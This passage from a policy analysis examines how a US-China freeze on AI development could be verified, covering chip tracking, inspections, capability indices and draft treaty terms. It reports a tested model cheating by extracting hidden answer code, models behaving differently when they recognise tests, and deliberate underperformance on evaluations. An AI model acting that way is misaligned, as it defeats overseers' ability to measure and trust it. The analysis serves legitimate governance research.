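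Governments could narrow these margins by demanding shipping records, which outside researchers don't have. They could also track new chips from the factory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips is feasible today and that governments could halt production as a last resort.

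Under a freeze, owners would still replace chips that break. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody reports a working chip as broken, hides it and collects a new one.

### Smuggled and home-made chips

The records are weakest for China. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. If the count of China's other chips is accurate, Epoch's range for smuggled chips puts the total between 1.6 and 2.9 million. A treaty that froze China "at its present level" could therefore set the limit anywhere in that range.

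China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some legal purchases are also hard to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports the least confidence in its estimates for Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI250X, because the two companies sold these chips worldwide and analysts have to estimate China's share. Nvidia's later legal models are easier to count because it designed them for China alone.

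Chinese companies would also have to admit to holding smuggled chips. An amnesty might persuade them to declare those chips, but the United States would then be rewarding the smugglers by allowing China a higher compute ceiling.

Chips that China makes for itself pose another problem, because inspectors can't learn much about a Chinese factory's output by tracking chips through TSMC and the foreign memory companies. They would need to visit the factory. The tracking system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would halt production at any plant that inspectors can't track. This amounts to a reporting duty for the United States and its allies, but it could make China's self-reliance plan depend on foreign inspectors, which Beijing would probably resist more than the limit on chips.

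### Counting on site

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none are removed. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to advanced AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says that inspections could be deployed now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

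Inspectors can check a declared stock of chips by examining a random sample. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the site has moved only 100, the chance falls to 26%. Sampling is good at catching large diversions from a declared stock, which matter most, but it can't find chips that nobody declared.

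### Power and satellite data

To find undeclared chips, inspectors would look for the buildings that hold them. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* does this for the largest sites, using satellite images and permits. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that such images give an independent check where permits and company statements fall short. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the identified sites hold only about 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

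Cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, needs large water-cooled plant that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test in which an automatic classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from this single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

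Electricity records have the same problem. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night, so steady use alone doesn't identify an AI site. The inspecting side would also need the utility's records, and the government it suspects may control the utility.

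These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A facility of that size could complete the example training run in three months. A discussion under the LessWrong post *Additional research for Plan A* gives a much larger median estimate for a secret project, 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any allowance for detection. A comment thread is a weak source, and the estimate is for a scenario set some years ahead, when the world has far more chips.

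Because of these gaps, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than searching for buildings. If every new chip has a known location, a search only has to find the ones that went missing before the agreement began.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors could verify a freeze on the stock of chips just by counting them. To verify a cap on the size of training runs, they would also have to check what the chips are doing, and most of the tools for that don't exist yet.

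*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, sets out the most detailed verification plan. Companies would declare what they used their large clusters for, and inspectors would check that the declarations were true and complete. Six fairly independent layers of evidence could support these checks. The first is security features inside the AI chips, which would keep a signed record of the chips' work. The second and third use separate devices, with taps on the cables between chips as one layer and sensors that measure things such as power as the other. The last three are whistleblower reports, interviews with staff and information from national intelligence agencies.

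The sensors would support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A company lists its jobs, and inspectors rerun random parts of them on a cluster that both sides trust. They also compare the chips' power use with what the listed jobs should have needed. If the jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

The share that counts as "nearly all" matters a lot. If inspectors can account for 95% of a stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 5% is 100,000 chips, enough to do the example run four times a year. Baker and colleagues say that outside sensors will always be imprecise and suit agreements where a small undeclared share is not a major concern.

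A company could also split a forbidden run into pieces that each look innocent. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic about catching this, but they assume that a cloud provider is watching its customers. In a breakout, the provider might be working with the government that ordered the run. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to read any code.

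Several proposals from 2026, all still at the design stage, would attach monitoring equipment to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs produce traffic with the same fingerprints. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that intercepted traffic could prove that no unreported training is under way, and looks at ways to stop data from travelling by hidden routes. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, also from MIRI, describes a complete system of this kind and asks specialists to point out its flaws.

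| Method | Ready to use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Yes, with access | Can't find undeclared chips |
| Production and sales records | Yes | About a million chips may stay untraced |
| Satellite images | Yes | Missed all four sites below 10 MW in one test |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Power and other sensors | Needs development | A small share of use escapes |
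| Network taps | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in AI chips | Partly | Researchers have repeatedly broken similar features |

The last row may be the most discouraging. These features already exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some in a trial with Anthropic. But Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's equivalents in 2024. Makers can't repair most hardware flaws after a sale, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

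The people working on a programme could provide evidence sooner than any other source. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret programme on that scale would have many potential whistleblowers. A government could keep the group much smaller, though, especially as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues also warn that a violator will choose the route that inspectors monitor least well. Excellent sensors in declared data centres help little if a rival can hide 100,000 chips somewhere else. Each extra verification method also raises the cost of monitoring, and in Gan's model a higher cost shortens the life of the agreement.

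### Why the errors fall unequally

The same margin of error has different consequences for the two sides. In the table, the follower has 2 million H100-equivalents and the leader has 14 million, close to the 7-to-1 ratio in Epoch AI's figures.

| Error | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hidden chips | 5% of its stock | 0.7% of its stock |
| 5% of compute unaccounted for | 100,000 chips | 700,000 chips |

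A hidden building of a given size adds far more to the follower's strength than to the leader's. The leader will therefore press for better searches, and will probably find the follower's reluctance suspicious. But sensors and accounting have percentage errors, which give the leader more room to cheat. A common standard of "95% accounted for" would allow the leader seven times as many unwatched chips as the follower. The leader's unexplained 5% would equal about a third of everything the follower owns.

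A fairer standard would limit the number of chips each side could leave unexplained. With a limit of 100,000, inspectors would have to account for 95% of the follower's compute and 99.3% of the leader's. The leader would bear most of the burden, and the sensors may not be precise enough.

The leader would also have to open more sites to inspection. If each site held 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would visit 20 in the follower's territory and 140 in the leader's, and each visit might expose something about how the leader trains its models. But fairly few companies own the leader's chips, since five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. These companies already publish accounts and apply for building permits, which is partly why outsiders know so much about them. The study behind the count of data centres probably missed some Chinese ones. So even without inspections,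 China can see American compute better than the United States can see Chinese compute. Inspections would reduce this advantage, and China might want something in return.

### Better methods on the same chips

Even if compute could be counted perfectly, freezing it would limit only the hardware. Algorithmic efficiency would keep rising, and estimates of how quickly vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it rises about threefold a year, while later estimates are about sixfold, or between 16-fold and 60-fold. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. A follower copying a leader's existing results can save far more compute than a leader saves at the frontier, and some measures include gains from better training data or from distillation.

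If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run at a ceiling of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start, or 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The efficiency gain also makes cheating easier, because a secret programme needs fewer chips to match the original run's results. The table starts from the example of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days.

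| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the ceiling buys after two years | Chips needed to match the original run after two years | Months until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 11,100 | 25 |
| 6× | 36× | 2,800 | 15 |
| 16× | 256× | 390 | 10 |
| 60× | 3,600× | 28 | 7 |

The last column uses the size below which satellites start to miss data centres. At the slowest rate, a run that needed a very conspicuous site at the start could fit into an inconspicuous one about two years later. Gan's example of a freeze that can hold until month 18.9 assumes that monitoring costs the same throughout. If efficiency rises while compute stays frozen, a given level of monitoring would probably cost more over time.

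The faster rows are less likely under a freeze than outside one, because researchers need compute to test new methods and followers would have fewer new models to distil. Nobody has measured how much these effects would slow progress. But a freeze on compute would clearly not freeze capability. If compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.6 a year and methods improve by a factor of 3, the combined gain is a factor of 7.8 a year. Under a freeze, only the factor of 3 from methods would remain, which is a little over half the old pace when measured in orders of magnitude.

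A fixed ceiling would not work over longer periods. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a halt might have to last decades. If threefold annual gains somehow continued for ten years, two chips would be enough for a training run that once took 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the threshold would have to keep falling, and raise the idea of restricting research into better methods. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to give governments time to prepare defences.

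### Hardware that keeps to a cap

Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let chips do some of the enforcement. A small additional processor sits next to each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. It can record what the chip does and can be set to block forbidden jobs. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in under two years and added to existing chips.

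Among the ways to keep one state from getting too far ahead, Aarne and Petrie discuss three caps:

- A cap on inputs would limit the size of a model, the amount of training data or the FLOP in a training run. The devices could check this fairly easily. But methods would keep improving, and the side with more chips could use its spare ones to find better methods.
- A cap on total compute in data centres would remove some of that advantage. It needs no special devices, since tracking chips through the supply chain would be enough.
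- A cap on tested capability would limit what the models can do, so better methods couldn't get round it. It depends on tests that a developer can't cheat, which are much harder to build. The side with more chips could also still run more copies of an equally capable model.

The choice between these caps partly determines whether the leader or the follower keeps an advantage. An input cap alone favours the leader. A cap on total compute can preserve the lead or let the follower catch up, depending on whether each side gets its own ceiling. A capability cap favours the follower most in principle, but the leader would still have more chips to use.

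Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to resist all such limits and to offer a "sovereignty guarantee" instead, a promise not to build weapons that threaten the other side's security. The follower has reason to refuse because of Powell's commitment problem: by the time such weapons became possible, it might be too weak to hold the leader to that promise. The devices could ease this problem a little if they were set to accept new rules only with the approval of all or most parties, since neither side could then drop the old rules overnight. Either side could still start making chips without the devices, but that takes time, and the other side might notice.

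Both sides would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if they can't agree on a joint design, each could build its own checking processor and put both on every chip, so that a job runs only when the two processors agree. They guess this might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The new devices wouldn't cover the millions of chips already in use. Some of those would need refitting, and inspectors would have to watch the rest. Chips missing from the original declaration would have no device, so the system would still depend on the accuracy of the first count.

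## Measuring and verifying capability

Even if each government knew exactly how many chips the other had, it would still have to guess what the other's systems can do. A limit on capability would address that directly, but capability has no natural unit. Barnett and Scher's list of about 400 research questions on AI governance includes how to measure the American lead.

Negotiators could choose from three kinds of measure. A combined index turns the results of many tests into one score. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A threshold test checks whether a model has a specific dangerous ability, such as doing AI research without human help.

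### How an index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a score from 0 to 100%. Models take different benchmarks, so Epoch AI borrows a method from education that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score a model should get:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

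C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the test results alone, then rescales capability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. If a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI, so a percentage-point gap on a single benchmark is a poor measure of a gap in capability.

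In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest among American models, at 162.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored highest among Chinese models, at 157.3. The top score has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's late-November page *GPT-5.2*.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so an agreement couldn't use the index to set a ratio limit. Kimi K3's score is 97% of Claude Fable 5's, but that doesn't mean it has 97% of the capability. Negotiators could only specify a gap in points, and a gap of a given size may not represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the statistical model.

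### From points to months

A gap of 5 points equals four months of progress if scores rise by 15 points a year, but ten months if they rise by 6. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) came out. Older kinds of model improved by 6 points a year.

Scores also jump from one model to the next, so the leader may never have had a model with exactly the follower's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, lists three ways to handle this. The table applies them to Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, using Epoch AI's September data.

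| Point of comparison | Score | Date | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next American frontier model above it (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 158.6 | 5 March | 4.4 months |
| Next one below it (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 156.2 | 5 February | 5.3 months |
| Trend line through the frontier models | 157.3 | About 10 February | 5.1 months |

scaling01 prefers the trend line. The three answers are within a month of each other, which is reassuring, but the scores themselves are less certain than that. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably somewhere between 1 and 9 points, or between one month and eight.

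The lead that a freeze preserves also depends on when it is signed. In early March 2026 the best American model was 10 points ahead of the best Chinese one, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. By mid-July the gap had halved. A freeze holding each side at its own level would therefore have preserved twice the lead if signed in March rather than July. The choice of measure can matter even more. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American model only 2.7% ahead that same March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).

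A freeze on each company would be even more sensitive to timing, because the companies keep overtaking each other. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months.

A model's score can also change without any change to the model, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in September and 155 in November, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows that model at 156, up from 154.6. These shifts equal about six weeks of progress. Under a ceiling of 155, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been legal in September and illegal in November, so an agreement would have to name an edition of the index and keep to it.

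A ceiling on general capability would also not constrain some specialised systems. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. A country could therefore train a model for hacking and stay well under the limit. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber skills, and a treaty would probably need a similar index.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known time horizons. It times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length here means how long the tasks take skilled people, not how long the model runs.

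If, for simplicity, a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar because the main problem with these systems is reliability. That is a good objection when deciding whether to rely on a model at work. But an attacker who can easily try many times may not need reliability, and on the same curve this model would complete 5% of tasks that take a person 300 hours. A treaty would have to choose the success rate based on the danger it is meant to prevent.

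Capability measurements have become much less precise as models have improved. METR gave a fairly narrow range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

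| Model | How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

For comparison, the range was 1.25 to 5.8 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

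METR does not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Each scoring rule is defensible. A model that breaks into the test software hasn't done the task but has shown a skill a government worried about cyberattacks would want to know about.

The disagreement is larger than the gap between the two countries. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours equals about 13 points, or 11 months of progress at the current pace, and the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 20 months.

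GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Claude Fable 5, which makes a time horizon of 270 hours hard to believe. METR similarly used other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond its rivals.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin points out that software scores every task, that few tasks penalize mistakes, and that METR timed only a small and unrepresentative group of people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. If Naam is right, measuring the ceiling in hours would overstate both sides' capabilities. It might still show fairly which side is ahead if both sides' models took the same tasks.

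METR has also tried measuring capability in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would get the same improvement. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain, and the models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This metric comes closer to what a freeze is meant to prevent, because it measures whether AI can speed up AI research. But a model's horizon would also rise if it became cheaper to run, even if its abilities stayed the same.

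### Tests for named dangers

Companies already use threshold tests in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for AI that can improve itself. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this level, but had to rely partly on scores from OpenAI because its own test gave no reliable result.

One advantage of a threshold in a freeze between unequal parties is that nobody has to measure the lead. Both sides may improve until they reach the forbidden capability, and harmless progress can continue. Because the limit is the same for both sides, it restricts the leader first.

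It is hard to agree on when someone has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. After reading the study and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

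A numerical threshold would be of limited help if progress can't be measured precisely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty capped improvement at twice the earlier rate, inspectors couldn't tell from this estimate whether Anthropic had exceeded the cap. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

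### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got the same result with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% with its own standard harness.

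The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. Treaty inspectors would need both kinds of measurement. They should run two countries' models in the same harness to compare them, but they need the best harness anyone can build to find out whether a model is dangerous, because that is what an attacker would use.

Companies can also change a model's score by changing how long it reasons. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at the highest reasoning setting and 43 at the lowest. That 14-point difference is more than three-quarters as large as the 18-point gap that Tom's Hardware reported between the leading American and Chinese models on the same index, though the two comparisons may use different versions of it.

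Companies currently want high scores, and Epoch AI says that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks. It adds that developers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively, in which case those models are further behind than they look. A capability ceiling would instead give companies a reason to score low. They could submit a model on its lowest setting, in a poor harness, or with safeguards that make it refuse the relevant tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports most of that model's scores with safeguards on, which is reasonable for customers, but inspectors would need scores with them off. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a careful inspector may underestimate their capability.

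During a freeze, better harnesses would raise capability even if nobody trained anything. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking rather than from larger models. An agreement that allows such improvements doesn't freeze capability, but if it forbids them, a small software company could break a treaty between two governments. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a model that was under the capability ceiling when a Chinese company released it might exceed the ceiling a year later when run with somebody else's software, and nobody can recall the copies.

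### Tests that are too easy

A test can't measure much further improvement once the strongest models have nearly mastered it. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, solves 32% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Less than a year later, the best model solves all of it. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, is 97%. On ARC-AGI, with the slope given earlier, a rise from 160 to 170 on the index would increase the expected score only from 95.5% to 99.4%, though it represents almost nine months of progress.

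A working freeze would slow the rate at which models reach the top scores on capability tests, because models would stop getting better. But the tests would need to be hard enough that the best models scored well below the maximum on the first day, or one side could break the freeze with almost no change in its models' scores. Inspectors would also have to keep the problems secret, since a company that had seen them could train a model to fail them.

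*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, argues that combined benchmark scores can reveal a rapid acceleration in capability. That might work for a large breakout, but a small one would be hidden by measurement error, since the 90% interval for a top model is about 3 points either way, which is nearly three months of normal progress.

### The leader's unreleased models

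All of these tests require access to a model, and the leader's best one may be private. Judging by its public models, Anthropic had been improving them 1.7 times as fast as before. When METR included unreleased models, the figure rose to 1.9. Over a year, the difference amounts to more than two months of progress at the old pace. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

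Anthropic's figure also comes from a private scale. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by hugobowne, the company adapted Epoch AI's index and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to know how far ahead Anthropic was would have to trust the company for both the model's results and the scale used to measure them.

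Measuring capability matters most on the starting date. If each side must stay at its own level, the leader gains by having inspectors count its strongest private model and by finishing as many models as possible before the deadline. If the ceiling for everyone is the best system in the world, somebody has to reveal what that system can do. If negotiators set the ceiling using only public models, the leader's private models might already exceed it when the leader signs.

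Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but many of their best models are open-weight, so American inspectors could test them without asking. American compute is easier for China to assess than Chinese compute is for the United States, because American companies publish a lot about their data centres. Each side could therefore offer access to what the other can't see, with the United States showing unreleased models and China showing chips.

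### What inspectors would learn

The METR study shows how difficult such access would be, even at a company that had invited the inspectors. METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

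These were American inspectors in American companies. If the inspectors worked for a rival government, a company would have much more reason to withhold information, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. To limit what inspectors learn, the company could let them send questions to a model over a network connection and see only the answers. They would get a score without learning how the company had trained the model. However, they couldn't tell whether the company had a better model, and they would find it harder to detect one that was deliberately underperforming. METR says that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

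A neutral body could run the tests and give each government only the result. It would still need access to the leader's strongest model, and the leader would have to trust the body's staff not to steal it.

### Limiting capability, inputs or both

A company can't evade a limit on capability by using better methods, but inspectors can test a model only after it exists. By then, a company that has exceeded the limit has the forbidden system and can copy it. The error in the index is also large compared with the time available to respond. In Gan's main example, three months of hidden progress would use up a quarter of the response window at the start of the freeze and about half of it after two years.

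Limits on inputs take effect earlier than limits on capability, and inspectors can count chips without access to a model. But input limits go out of date. Aarne and Petrie say that technical thresholds for chips are always imperfect and that the parties should expect to renegotiate them. To renegotiate a cap sensibly, the parties would need to know how fast AI methods are improving, and current estimates differ widely.

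Capability limits and compute limits can therefore each make up for a weakness in the other. Inspectors could test new models trained with a known amount of compute to measure how much more capability that amount produces each year, and the parties could lower the compute cap to match. Compute records would help inspectors find unreleased models. If a company's records show a three-month training run on 100,000 chips, inspectors know that a model should exist and can ask to test it.

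Neither limit would detect a secret model in a secret data centre. Capability tests cover only the models that developers hand over, so the search for hidden chips would remain the main defence against a breakout. Using both limits would also cost more and expose more of the leader's research than counting chips alone. Inspectors could reduce this burden by counting chips everywhere but testing only models from training runs above a certain size. That threshold would have to fall as training methods improved.

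## Proposed terms for a freeze between unequal parties

The two governments have to agree on what to limit and what each gets in return before inspectors can count or test anything. Neither has published terms for a freeze, but American researchers have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, contains a full treaty text with commentary. *AI 2040*, released by AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents Plan A as a story running to 2040, intended as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

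| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops, and when | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence, once the agreement takes effect | New training during negotiations; later, all progress beyond top human level, from the mid-2030s |
| Who keeps the lead | Both sides keep the models they have, and neither can build much better ones | Nobody, because other companies catch up |
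| What the follower receives | A halt to American progress and a founding seat on the governing council | Published research, an equal ceiling and access to every model |
| What inspectors check | Where chips are, what they compute, what researchers work on | Much the same, in jointly audited data centres |
| After a breach | Sanctions, then other ways to disrupt the offender's programme | Each side can destroy the other's compute |

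### A low ceiling for everyone

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. At 40% utilisation, as in the earlier example, 16 H100s take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A site with 100,000 H100s passes 10²⁴ in seven hours. Inspectors could therefore mostly ignore small owners, but weekly visits to a large site would be too infrequent.

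Both countries have already trained models above this ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for China's DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and neither was the strongest model of its time. The ceiling would apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the draft's disadvantages. But the United States would still have better models and more chips to run them on throughout the halt. It would lose the chance to pull further ahead. For models already in use, the draft works much like a freeze in place, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably object that this would keep China in second place permanently.

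The follower could try to catch up under the ceiling by using better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the earlier example's run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over five years. The draft therefore also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence and limits medium-sized runs to approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Inspectors would interview these people and rely on whistleblowers.

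Most people will dislike the draft's ban on research, and Scher and colleagues dislike it too. They argue that without a ban, continued research would shrink the size of cluster that inspectors must watch by a factor of three every year. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. A single discovery can shrink it faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of normal progress. Inspectors might have little warning of a similar discovery during the halt.

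The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement. Other countries could join the council later, and the two governments would press all other countries to sign. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to any means a government has of disrupting a project.

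Those penalties look more convincing against a small country than against either founder. Neither founder could sanction the other without hurting itself, and an attack would risk nuclear war. If one broke the agreement, the other would probably just resume its own programme, as in Gan's game. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, the offender could move quickly. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them, which might force an offender to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against this because they thought strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough, and that people should keep the benefits of existing AI.

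### Plan A: one ceiling that rises

The order of steps in Plan A matters a lot to the follower. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a forum post, each country first declares its compute, and then everyone pauses new training while negotiators work out the rest. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, a year before AI would have fully automated AI research.

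In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a single capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time, and everyone in the world can use the results. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Under the plan, superintelligence follows in 2040.

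So the follower accepts a freeze in place only during the first pause, and knows from the start that both sides will then have the same ceiling. Public research then helps the follower reach that ceiling. AI Futures Project expects China to agree because China is losing the race and would gain from what Astral Codex Ten calls "an enforced tie".

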